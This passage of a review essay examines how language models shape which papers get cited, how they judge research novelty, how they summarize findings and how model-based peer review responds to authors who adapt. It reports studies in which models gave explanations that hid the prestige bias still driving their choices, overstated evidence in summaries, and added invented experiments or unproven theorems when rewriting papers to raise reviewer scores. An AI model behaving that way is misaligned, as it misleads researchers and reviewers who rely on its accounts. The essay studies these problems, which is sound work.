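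So a search-connected model can broaden what one specialist reads, but it may not broaden what a whole field reads, because a hundred specialists might all receive the same additions. No published study seems to have tested this with current research agents searching freely. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search, but they measured only the tone of its citations. About 10% of its sentences contrasted the cited work with the author's own, compared with 33% of the human sentences in the same sample. Having fewer contrasts could indirectly hurt little-known papers, because people cite their newest and least-cited sources when they draw such contrasts.

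### Visible fame and authors' names

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, 2026) showed eight models ten computer science papers at a time and asked which one best answered a research question. Each paper came with its abstract, venue, citation count and details of its authors' careers. To isolate the effect of fame, the researchers then swapped the venues, citation counts and career details between famous and obscure papers and left the titles and abstracts unchanged.

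The swap changed 39.2% of the picks overall, and 22% to 27% of those made by the three leading commercial models in the test. Papers from the most prestigious group made up 30% of the candidates but received 52.1% of the picks when shown with their real details. Their share fell to 32.5% after the swap, which removed most of their advantage.

Other results from the same experiment are less clear. Only 40.9% of the changed picks went to a paper whose details were now more prestigious than the original pick's. The models also ran at their default settings, where the same question can get different answers, so chance may account for some of the changes. Leading models are sensitive to prestige, but inventing it doesn't reliably get a paper picked. When Jinadu and colleagues gave middling papers invented prestige, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked them slightly less often than they would have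 at random.

Telling a model to ignore fame changes its explanations more than its choices. A strong instruction to judge only the content cut the share of explanations that mentioned prestige from 31.6% to 7.6%, but the share of picks that changed fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%. A user who read the explanations would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Hiding information about prestige is safer. *Leveraging LLM-based agents for social science research* (2025) found that this weakened the preference for highly cited papers in two of the models in a simulated research community.

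Authors' names can also affect the choice. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2025) tested four models on 660 articles from 22 fields. Each model picked the ten most relevant works from part of each article's real reference list, in which every author had an invented name that was clearly male or female. When papers by either gender were in the minority, GPT-4o picked those with men's names about 9% more often than those with women's names. Claude Sonnet favored whichever gender was in the majority, by about 4%. When the numbers were equal, no model showed a clear bias. Telling the models to treat authors neutrally made little difference.

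These effects are small for a single reference, but they could add up over many papers. If the preference for the majority extended beyond gender, which He did not test, it would also be a problem for other outsiders.

### Choices without signs of fame

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without a search tool or signs of which papers were famous. They collected 120 real papers, each with between 50 and 500 citations, on knowledge distillation, a method of training a small model to imitate a larger one. For each of 120 tasks, a program drew 30 of the papers at random, and a model wrote a short review or opinion piece that could cite at most ten of them. The model received the real titles and abstracts, but with invented authors, random years and no venues or citation counts.

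Even a model with no preferences would cite some papers more than others by chance. Suppose it is given three panels of four papers and cites two from each at random. A paper on all three panels has a one in eight chance of being cited every time, so being cited every time is only weak evidence that the model favors it. To measure the effect of chance in their experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues took the panels each model was given, drew as many papers at random as the model had cited, and repeated this 150 times. The most-cited tenth of the papers got 15.6% of these random citations.

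The most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of a model's actual citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's twelve most-cited papers averaged about 30 citations each, although a typical paper appeared on only 30 panels. Every model had at least two of the 120 papers that it never cited, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 20. If a model chose at random, the probability that it would pass over a given paper on 30 panels in a row would be (2/3)³⁰, or about one in 190,000.

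The models also largely favored the same papers. Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much more or less often each model cited each paper than random choice would predict. One component, roughly a ranking shared by all the models, explained 68% to 73% of the variation in these preferences. The average correlation was 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies and 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company.

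The models tended to favor papers about the core method over papers about applications such as 3D object detection. GPT-4o mini showed the opposite tendency when it selected papers for a whole conference, so models don't favor theory over practice in every task.

The preferences depend mostly on a paper's content, not its exact wording. Several models rewrote all the titles and abstracts, and GPT-5 mini's preferences among the most faithful rewrites were almost identical to its original ones. When the researchers gave each title and abstract another paper's invented author, year and place in the list, the preferences stayed with the text. Content accounted for about 90% of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences. Another 5% came from the invented details, mostly the surname, even though they were unrelated to the paper.

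The result depends on the limit of ten citations. In trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference.

### Whether the models share good judgment

The models might agree because the papers they favor are the best ones to cite. To see whether informed readers would make the same choices, Alemohammad and colleagues gave eight specialists the same panels and limit. The specialists completed 53 of the 120 tasks, and the table compares them with the models on those 53. The specialists only selected papers, so the researchers also had the models do the tasks without writing any text.

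| Who chose | Citations to the top tenth of papers | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18.7% | 1.6 |
| Specialists, pooled | 18.9% | 2 |
| Models writing a text | 24.5–31.9% | 8–26 |
| Models only selecting | 22.9–34.5% | 6–53 |

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. One specialist completed 41 of the 53 tasks, so the pooled figures are little help in judging how much specialists differ from one another. The choices were also oddly close to random. Preferences estimated from one half of the specialists' tasks had almost no correlation with those from the other half (0.03), although all the tasks concerned one subject and a reader with firm views about which papers mattered should have picked the same ones repeatedly. The main annotator may have tried to vary the selection or got tired of reading the same abstracts.

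Alemohammad and colleagues say that the results don't change without this person. However, that leaves only 12 tasks, in which each paper appears about three times, too few to reveal much of a preference. They also estimate that any preference the specialists had was at most 7.5% as strong as the average model's. This suggests that these specialists are unlikely to share a strong preference, but it doesn't show that the models' preference is bad. For a general review of knowledge distillation, a paper on the core method is probably more useful than one on 3D object detection.

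The experiment had no independent rating of the papers' quality, and the researchers leave open whether the models learned the field's citation habits or reached similar judgments. Several specialists could help settle this by comparing pairs of papers, one favored by the models and one neglected, without knowing which was which.

Even good judgment can be a problem when everyone shares it. The first review to cite the ten most useful papers helps its readers, but the hundredth to cite the same ten adds little, much as the last chemist to join the more popular theory adds little in Kitcher's example. The test also left out papers with fewer than 50 citations, where most neglected ideas would be.

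### Using several models

If models share a preference, using several of them will not remove it. Suppose two models both cite paper X 20 percentage points more often than chance, but one cites paper Y 20 points too often and the other 20 points too rarely. Using them equally corrects the error for Y and leaves the one for X untouched. If the models' separate preferences are unrelated and about equally strong, the excess repetition with *L* models is roughly

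excess = shared part + separate part / *L*

Two reference lists by the same model had on average 0.496 more papers in common than expected by chance. When the lists came from an equal mix of all eleven models, the figure was 0.356. By these figures, about 0.34 of the excess is common to the different models, so adding any number of similar models would still leave 69% of the single-model excess.

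Alemohammad and colleagues also searched for the best unequal mix of models and tested it on tasks they had not used to choose it. The mix included only the three models with the weakest preferences and dropped the other eight, yet 55% of the excess remained. With the best single model, 60% remained, so a university that wants more varied references would gain more from choosing its model carefully than from paying for several. Changing the search tool wouldn't help with this part of the problem either, because the panels were already random.

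### When model-written papers join the pool

Alemohammad and colleagues then made the models' own papers candidates for citation. They used eight OpenAI and Google models and left out the Claude models, which could not keep to the citation limit over repeated rounds. Each round added 120 model-written papers to the pool. By the twelfth round, only 120 of the 1,440 papers in the pool were real, so a panel of 30 contained two or three real papers on average.

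In the first round, the models cited a real paper 33% of the times they saw it. By the last round, the average was 63%, and one model reached 92%. Yet the real papers' share of all citations fell from 100% to about 16%, because the panels contained so few of them.

This could happen without any change in the models' preferences. If a model always picks real papers first, each paper on a panel of 30 real papers has a one in three chance of being among the ten winners, while both real papers win on a panel that has only two. Within the same round, real papers did better when they faced fewer other real papers, which supports this explanation. For the most sensitive model, each additional real paper on the panel lowered a real paper's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points.

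The models agreed much less about the generated papers, where the correlation between their preferences was 0.20, compared with 0.68 for the real ones. The drop suggests that they had partly learned from their training data how the field regards its existing literature, since good judgment alone should have carried over to papers they had never seen. If so, models might disagree more about a truly new paper than about an old one. But generated papers may also differ less in quality than real ones, which would lower the correlation too.

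### What authors who use models cite

Evidence from real papers suggests the opposite. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) first studied what people read, using records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers. The records showed whether each reader came from Google or from Bing, which added a GPT-4 chatbot in February 2023. After that date, Bing users opened books 26.3% more often than Google users did, and the papers they opened were slightly newer and had fewer citations than those Google users opened.

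Kusumegi and colleagues then examined 101.6 million citations in preprints from three archives. They counted an author as a language model adopter from the first abstract that a detector flagged, and compared adopters with similar authors who had no flagged abstracts. Adopters became 11.9% more likely to cite books. The works they cited were about four and a half months (0.379 years) newer and had 2.34% lower citation impact. The researchers conclude that models lead researchers to a more diverse body of knowledge and do not reinforce the canon.

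The changes are small, and the last may partly follow from the others, because younger papers have had less time to collect citations. The detector also identifies people who write with a model, and they may not use one to search for papers. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that the models caused the changes, and their data end in June 2024, before tools such as Deep Research were released.

Adopters may also have moved to newer subjects. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) found that economics working papers that disclosed AI use cited literature 1.24 years newer than other papers did. Excluding papers that mention AI in the title or abstract reduced the difference to 0.54 years, which could be due to chance. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded the core AI fields from their main analysis, but researchers in other fields also write about AI.

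A published criticism of their work concerns a different result, that adopters write more papers. When adoption is dated from an author's first flagged paper, the month before has no flagged paper and is therefore more likely to be a slow one, which can make output seem to jump. In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that this happens but find the effect too small to explain the rise. A slow month has no obvious effect on the average age of an author's references, so this problem should affect the citation results less.

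Kusumegi and colleagues may have reached different results from Algaba and colleagues because authors who use a language model don't simply paste in the citations it generates from its training data. They may search with it, discard the famous papers they already know, and keep the suggestions that are new to them. Newer technology can't explain the difference, because both studies examined models from the same period.

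Both findings could also be true because the studies measured different things. Suppose ten authors would each have cited a different paper with 100 citations, but a model leads them all to cite the same paper, which has only 20. The average citation count of their references falls from 100 to 20, which looks like a move away from well-known papers, but the number of different papers they cite falls from ten to one. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the age, type and popularity of references, but not how often different authors chose the same ones. Alemohammad and colleagues did measure this, but only for models working without an author.

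The models in the experiment could also cite only ten papers, and their preferences disappeared when that limit was removed. Most journal articles have room for far more than ten references, and researchers who write with models seem to use that room. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that, among 69,209 health informatics papers, those written with a model's help had longer reference lists that covered more varied topics. They warn that a broader list isn't necessarily better, since some of the extra citations may have little to do with the argument. A neglected paper may therefore appear in a long reference list but still be missing from the short answer a researcher gets when asking a model what to read first.

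## Whether model answers and summaries misstate what is new

A model's answer about a possible research project may cite only real, relevant papers and still mislead the researcher about what is already known. It may overstate what earlier papers established, or omit the limits and disagreements that kept the question open. The researcher might then abandon an unanswered question, and a reviewer who relied on such an answer might conclude that an original paper adds little.

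### Open questions that sound half answered

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at COLM, a conference on language models. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and reviewers had accepted them as new, so the questions were probably open until the papers came out. The models could search only papers from before the conference's deadline, and the search excluded the paper that answered the question.

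Each model answered twice, in separate sessions. In the first, a researcher about to start a project asked whether anyone had already studied the question. In the second, the model was given the papers it had found in the first and had to answer yes or no, with a probability.

Two models then sorted the normal answers into three groups. An "open" answer stated plainly that nobody had studied the question and described earlier work consistently with that. A "studied" answer stated that somebody had. The rest were "hedged", for example because they called the question open but described earlier papers as having done most of the work. The reporting gap, in percentage points, is

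gap = 100 × [P(direct judgment is "no") − P(normal answer is "open")]

GPT-6 Astra judged 39 of the 40 questions unstudied when asked directly, but only three of its normal answers stated this plainly.

| Model | Judged unstudied | Plainly called open | Reporting gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
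| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

One question was whether a handful of a person's past decisions helps a model predict which personal information that person will share in a conversation. Sol's normal answer began, "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." The answer cited a study that simulates people's privacy decisions and described the broad claim as "difficult to present as new". When asked directly whether the same evidence showed that the question had been answered, Sol said no and put the chance of an earlier study at 30%. After reading the full text, Sol agreed that the cited study had tested other privacy settings and used much more of each person's history. The study therefore left open whether a handful of decisions is enough.

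The models were much clearer about questions that an earlier study had answered. When given that study, they reported it clearly in 88% to 100% of normal answers, so general caution doesn't explain the gap.

A hedge can be good advice if an earlier paper had already answered most of the question, but usually it hadn't. In their answers to the 40 questions, the models described a cited paper 43 times as answering the question or missing only one core part of it. In 34 of these cases, the paper differed in several core parts. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of these 34 descriptions. Astra graded how much each paper covered, so these counts also depend on a model's reading.

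### Stronger models and closer papers

Zyskind also gave 22 models the same papers and compared their results with a public index of capability. More capable models judged more accurately whether a question was open (correlation 0.65), but they also had larger reporting gaps (correlation 0.81).

Part of the second correlation follows from how the gap is defined. A weak model that wrongly judges open questions to be studied has fewer correct judgments to obscure, and some older models had negative gaps. But more capable models also gave fewer plain "open" answers to the COLM questions, which the definition can't explain. Among the 16 current models, the correlation between capability and the gap was 0.59, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 0.89.

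Closely related earlier work seems to cause much of the hedging. Zyskind changed one or two core parts of published research questions so that no known paper answered them. Each model received the paper behind the original question and three others on the same topic. Replacing the original question's paper with another on the topic cut the share of hedged answers from 61% to 33%, although the models judged more than 90% of the questions open with either set of papers.

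Hedging fell by about 50 points for each OpenAI model, but by only 12 for Sonnet and 5 for Fable, and it rose slightly for Opus. Anthropic's models recalled most of the missing papers, which may be why removing them had less effect. Across all six models, the replacement cut hedging by 47 points when a model didn't recall the paper and by 14 when it did.

Answers misstated the novelty of very strange questions less often than that of plausible ones. Zyskind built some questions by combining real terms that rarely or never appear together in published papers, much like the new keyword pairs in the grant experiment. Answers implied that earlier work had covered some or all of the question for 19% of plausible combinations, 7% of far-fetched ones and 1% of nonsensical ones. So the questions most at risk are those closely related to a known paper. Many of these are routine follow-ups, but they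 also include direct challenges to famous results.

### A plainer answer

The proposed correction is a fixed answer template, which doesn't require a better model. The answer starts with the model's direct judgment, then explains what the closest paper leaves unanswered, based on the model's own check of that paper, and then presents other papers as related work. With this template, Astra's share of plain "open" answers on the COLM questions rose from 8% to 95%. When all six models read the same papers, their combined share rose from 52% to 92%.

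Simply telling the models to begin with their judgment raised the share only from 52% to 63%, because later paragraphs still made the earlier work sound nearly complete. The gaps also varied with the researcher's wording. Of the phrasings Zyskind tried with Astra and Sonnet, "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gaps.

Nobody has shown that hedged answers stop people from doing research. The readers in the experiment were also models. They had to recommend pursuing the project as new, pursuing it while explaining what it adds, or dropping it. They recommended explaining what it adds after 84% of the answers that weren't plainly open and 23% of those that were. But only one answer in 240 led a reader to recommend dropping the project, and authors normally have to explain what their work adds anyway.

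The template's effect also varied between pairs of reader models. The share of recommendations to explain the contribution barely changed with one pair (52% before and 49% after) but fell from 70% to 39% with another. The phrase "substantially studied" might influence a doctoral student with one year of funding left more than it influences a model.

### Findings that lose their limits

A summary of a single paper can also make a question look settled. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three kinds of broadening: dropping a limit on whom a finding applies to, putting a past-tense result in the present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation.

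One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. This wording omits the doses, the placebo and the 26-week period, so a reader is less likely to ask what happens after 26 weeks.

The table gives the share of texts with at least one broad conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts. The last column gives the results for requests that included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

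| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in summaries from every model tested this way except Claude. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with those written by experts who summarize research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which didn't differ clearly from the articles.

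The measure is strict enough that a change from "reduced" to "reduces" counts as broadening, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader claim. They suggest in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* that people who helped train the models may have preferred answers that sounded widely applicable. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers another explanation, that models read a claim without a stated quantity more broadly than its author may have intended.

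### Newer models and reports on many papers

All of those models are now old, but the problem remains. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven newer systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one program collected supporting evidence from the cited documents and another looked for limits and contradictions. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5, where a score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion materially overstated the evidence.

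On the largest of four sets of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, the range for material overstatement, compared with 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude models had stayed closest to the source when summarizing a single text, but that advantage doesn't seem to extend to combining many texts. The overstatement rates may be too high, because a person who scored a sample of the conclusions agreed with only 62% of the grading model's verdicts of material overstatement.

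In one severe case, a report claimed that a method "fundamentally resolves" the difficulty of training a model on data that differ between institutions, but the papers it cited showed that performance still falls as the differences grow. A reader of the report would have no reason to work on the problem.

Overstatement was greater when the user asked which of two approaches looked more promising. Such an answer could make one approach look like the obvious choice to Kitcher's chemists when the two are nearly tied.

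The systems opened few of the documents they cited, 19% for Luna and 2% for Sonnet. For the rest, Luna relied almost entirely on short extracts in the search results. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and instructed the systems to match each claim to its evidence, the share of materially overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Supplying only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

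### What literature reviews leave out

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compares AI tools with a published human review of 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. Only 18 of the articles discuss it substantially, and the rest mention it in passing.

Three tools received all 102 articles, and each recognized the 18 substantial ones. But they also classed many passing mentions as substantial. Claude Code did this with 34 articles, NotebookLM with 65 and Codex with 66, so a newcomer relying on Codex would count 84 substantial studies instead of 18.

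The tools also wrote reviews and were told not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. NotebookLM still asserted "absolute consensus" on one point. One review wrongly described the plume as moist, as several of the articles do. The original 1968 definition has dry air above a moist layer. An expert who had not worked on the human review gave the tools 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 for accuracy and only 2.3 to 2.5 for insight. These scores cover one topic and come from one reader. The other reader, who had led the human review, gave higher scores.

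There is less evidence on omissions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found no distortions by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in 75 answers about cancer research papers. But the models it tested tended to leave out the same information, so a second model would be a poor check for omissions by the first. *LLMs for Academic Workflows* (2026) found that generated reviews omitted influential studies, possibly in part because the tools had access to few archives.

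Neither result shows that the tools drop minority findings in particular. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) predicts that models will favor mainstream content because of their statistical nature, but does not measure whether they do. No published test seems to have measured how often summaries omit well-supported dissenting results, or how often the tools miss work in languages other than English. Most research on these tools concerns medicine, and other fields largely lack comparable benchmarks, according to *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of 34 papers.

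### When old ideas look new

Tools also make the opposite error and miss earlier work. When Al Kalbani and colleagues had five tools search for the 102 articles, the best found 42 and all five together found 57. Each tool found only 4 to 12 of the 18 substantial ones. Much of the shortfall came from lack of access, so a tool may report no earlier work because the relevant articles are behind a paywall. After the researchers signed in through a university library, Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15.

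In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of Erdős's problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that one of these problems, number 397, turned out to have been a question in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), citing a public register of AI work on Erdős's problems, reports that AI systems had obtained results with little human help on 57 problems for which nobody had found comparable earlier work, and on 24 for which somebody found such work after the AI result.

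People make this mistake without AI too. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the mathematicians Sawhney and Sellke note that people had wasted effort on Erdős problems that others had already solved.

A stricter check for earlier work can reject nearly everything. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often the novelty checks that automated research systems use to screen ideas miss copied work, and how often they reject good ideas. They disguised 95 published papers as 380 new proposals, and for good ideas they used 400 generated ones that researchers later realized at least in part. One check caught all 380 copies but also rejected 96% of the good ideas. Another accepted every good idea and every copy.

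Two checks did well at both catching copies and accepting good ideas. CoI-Agent, an existing check, caught 368 copies and rejected 3.8% of the good ideas. The researchers' own check, which compares a proposal with earlier work claim by claim, caught 367 and rejected 1.5%. But the roughly 20 papers given to a check always included the original, so the test didn't measure whether the check could find it, which is the hard part. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues found in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) that small differences in the prompt can also change verdicts on novelty.

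The same difficulty limits Zyskind's template, which repeats the model's judgment whether or not it is right. In one test, Astra judged questions that had been answered by published papers missing from its list. For 14 of these questions it also failed to recall the paper, and it wrongly judged about 11 of the 14 unstudied. The template would have presented those mistakes in its first sentence, without the hedging that might have prompted a researcher to keep looking.

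## Whether the effects grow as authors and models adapt

Most experiments on model reviewers measure a preference once, using papers whose authors had not yet reacted to it. Two feedback loops could turn a small preference into a large one. Authors learn what reviewers like, so they may write papers that resemble the ones that already scored well with model reviewers. Companies also train new models on recent text, which may include model-written reviews, and the new models would then learn from those reviews how to judge papers.

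How much a feedback loop amplifies an effect depends on how much of each change carries over to the next round. Suppose a preference pushes papers one step toward a certain style, and half of each round's push carries over to the next. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches two steps, so the loop doubles the original effect. If 90% carries over, the total approaches ten steps. The effect grows without limit only if the push doesn't fade between rounds. No published study seems to have measured the share that carries over in peer review, but several have tested parts of the loops.

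### Writing for a model reviewer

Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 papers from ICLR 2026 without running any new experiments, and compared model reviewers' scores before and after. Across 24 combinations of instructions and models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. Scores rose more with GPT reviewers than with Claude. The rewriting models were also GPT models, so the GPT reviewers may have given higher scores to text like their own.

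Most of the edits changed the style. Per paper, the rewrites added about 52 hedging words such as "may" and removed 29, and added 34 words of emphasis such as "robust" and removed 23. But when Baumann and colleagues read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, they found an invented experiment in one and a new theorem without a proof in another. Part of the rise in scores may therefore come from false content that the model reviewers failed to detect, which would be a worse problem than scores that depend on word choice.

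No human reviewers assessed the rewritten papers, so some of the rise in scores could also reflect clearer explanations. In tests of *APRES* (2026), a system that revises papers to satisfy a scoring rubric, the revised version beat the human original in 79% of comparisons. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated repeated rounds of review and revision and found that revisions fixed 81 of 174 problems that authors could address by changing the text. In a separate test, a model polished 40% of the text of human papers while preserving the reported results, and the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

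Such gains help an author only while other authors don't have them. If every score rose by 0.45, a conference that accepts a fixed share of papers would still accept the same ones. But an author who then stopped rewriting would fall behind, so all authors would have to keep rewriting without benefiting from it.

Li and colleagues found that studies exposing the failures or risks of AI models kept getting low scores from model reviewers even after rewriting. With GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, these papers averaged 5.00 before revision and 4.75 after five revisions, although several had been accepted at ICLR. In another comparison, three models scored such papers 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers proposing new methods that had received the same human scores. If authors can't raise a low score by rewriting, they may choose a different project next time. The loop would then affect which ideas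 people study as well as how they write about them, but the simulation didn't include authors who change topics.

Adapting to a model can also improve the science. ICML reports that Google's Paper Assistant Tool commented on about 4,500 papers before the 2026 deadline, and NeurIPS (2026) and ICLR have since offered the same tool. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that 87% of the ICML authors who responded said the tool had made their papers clearer. Andreas and colleagues report that 35.4% of respondents with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps in the theory. A shared tool might still make papers more alike in substance if it recommended the same extra experiment to thousands of authors.

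### Similar wording and similar ideas

The rewritten papers in Baumann and colleagues' experiment also became more alike. The average similarity between the embeddings of their abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529, or 6.5%. (The researchers say they compared 6,903 pairs, but 60 papers form only 1,770 pairs, so it is unclear which texts they compared.) The researchers warn of an "intellectual monoculture", but the papers still described largely the same research as before, so most of the rise probably comes from changes in wording.

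This makes similarity in real publications difficult to interpret. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, compared more than 26,000 full papers from eight fields with samples of work from the preceding five years. They kept the samples the same size so that growth in the literature couldn't by itself produce more matches. The share of text that closely resembled recent work rose from an average of 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025, when a quarter of papers contained at least one matching passage.

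Doron-Arad and Mossel also had a model check whether matching passages expressed the same scientific idea. It found about 26 such pairs a year in 2015–2020 and 92 a year in 2021–2025. But they checked only passages with similar wording. Suppose ten pairs of papers make the same point every year, and eight of the pairs used to word it differently. If everyone adopts the same phrasing, the count rises from two to ten, even though the papers share no more ideas than before.

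The rise also began in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, so language models can't have started it. Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest that models may be speeding up an older trend, but don't claim to have established the cause. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in computer science abstracts. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that by September 2024 models had modified 23.0% of sentences in the abstracts most similar to another paper's, and 18.7% in the least similar. Models may make abstracts more alike, or people in crowded fields may use models more.

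### Whether model-assisted reviews favor model-assisted papers

Authors would have another reason to write with a model if reviewers who use models preferred model-assisted papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) looked for this preference in reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. It counted a text as model-assisted if its word frequencies suggested that a model had written more than 15% of it.

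Model-assisted reviews scored model-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, and other papers 0.25 points higher. The difference may not reflect a preference for model-assisted text, because the model-assisted papers were weaker on average. Suppose reviewers who use models add half a point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones, regardless of whether a model helped write them. If 60% of model-assisted papers and 30% of the others are weak, the average increase is 0.30 points for the first group and 0.15 for the second.

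To reduce this problem, Sharma and colleagues compared scores within each of 10,945 papers that had received both human and model-assisted reviews. They subtracted each paper's average human score from its average model-assisted score. The difference was 0.340 points for model-assisted papers and 0.244 for the others, leaving a possible preference of 0.096 points, about a quarter of the original estimate. The test looked for favoritism in only one direction and gave a *p*-value of 0.058, just short of the usual standard for significance. A two-sided test would roughly double that value.

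Even this comparison doesn't remove the effect of leniency toward weak papers, because a weak paper benefits from it whoever wrote it. Sharma and colleagues therefore set aside one human score per paper to measure quality and compared papers within four quality groups. The estimated preference ranged from −0.09 to +0.37 points and wasn't statistically significant in any group. The largest estimate came from a group with only 29 model-assisted papers.

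A preference of 0.096 points would rarely change a decision. If one of a paper's four reviewers used a model, the paper's average score would rise by 0.024 points.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write entire reviews. Relative to human reviewers' scores, its scores were 0.625 points higher for model-assisted papers than for other papers at ICLR 2025. This difference disappeared among accepted papers. GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, so the weakest papers gained the most relative to their human scores.

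These results make strong favoritism unlikely in the reviews studied, but only 3.3% of ICLR 2025 papers counted as model-assisted, and reviewers now use newer models. In Li and colleagues' simulation, three newer models scored papers written entirely by a model 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than human papers on the same topics. Annotators then compared the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps in favor of the generated paper. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgments and the generated one in 10, a split that could easily be due to chance. The generated papers contained predicted results instead of real experiments.

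*AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform that uses language models as reviewers, reports the opposite pattern. Generated submissions scored lower than human ones among both accepted and rejected papers. The evidence that authors can raise a model's score by revising for it is therefore stronger than the evidence that models favor generated text in general.

### Models trained on model-written reviews

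In the repeated citation rounds described earlier, only the papers changed. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* examines what happens when the models change too. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on ICLR's official reviews from 2018 to 2023. They had this model review papers from ICLR 2024, then trained it further on mixtures of its own reviews and the official ones, with its own making up 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the mixture. Each version then reviewed the same 2,000 papers, which the researchers had kept out of all the training.

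They measured the variety of ratings by their entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p*(rating) × log₂ *p*(rating)

The model's ratings were less varied after further training on only generated reviews. Their entropy was 2.31 when the model was trained only on official reviews and 2.18 after the further training. Using five ratings equally often would give an entropy of 2.32, and 2.18 is equivalent to using about four and a half equally often. The share of 6s rose from 33.4% to 40.0%, while the share of 3s fell from 20.1% to 11.2%. Entropy was already down to 2.14 when a third of the reviews in the further training were generated.

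The text of the reviews also became less varied. Three reviews of the same paper by the model trained on fully generated reviews were about 11% closer together, measured by the distance between embeddings, than three by the model trained on official reviews. Its reviews of different papers were about 5% less spread out. In one example, the review from the model trained on official reviews named a specific method missing from the paper's comparisons, while the other model's review repeated that the results were "not convincing enough".

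In a second step, the researchers compared a model that had already trained on a mixture with 33% generated reviews to one that had trained only on official reviews. Each then trained on a new mixture that included its own reviews. The first model's reviews of the same paper were 3.0% to 7.9% closer together than the second model's, and the gap grew with the share of generated reviews in the new mixture. When the second step used only official reviews, the earlier exposure left no consistent loss of variety, so one round of official reviews was enough to reverse most of the effect, at least after modest exposure.

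The researchers also tried to restore variety without retraining the model. For 500 papers, they calculated the average difference between the model's internal representation of an official review and that of its own review. They then added a fraction of this difference to the model's internal activations as it wrote new reviews, a technique called activation steering.

| Measure | Official reviews only | Generated reviews only | Generated reviews, with steering |
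|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with official ratings | 74.6% | 72.5% | 73.4% |
| Entropy of ratings | 2.31 | 2.18 | 2.20 |
| Variety across papers | 0.610 | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| Variety among reviews of one paper | 0.159 | 0.142 | 0.132 |

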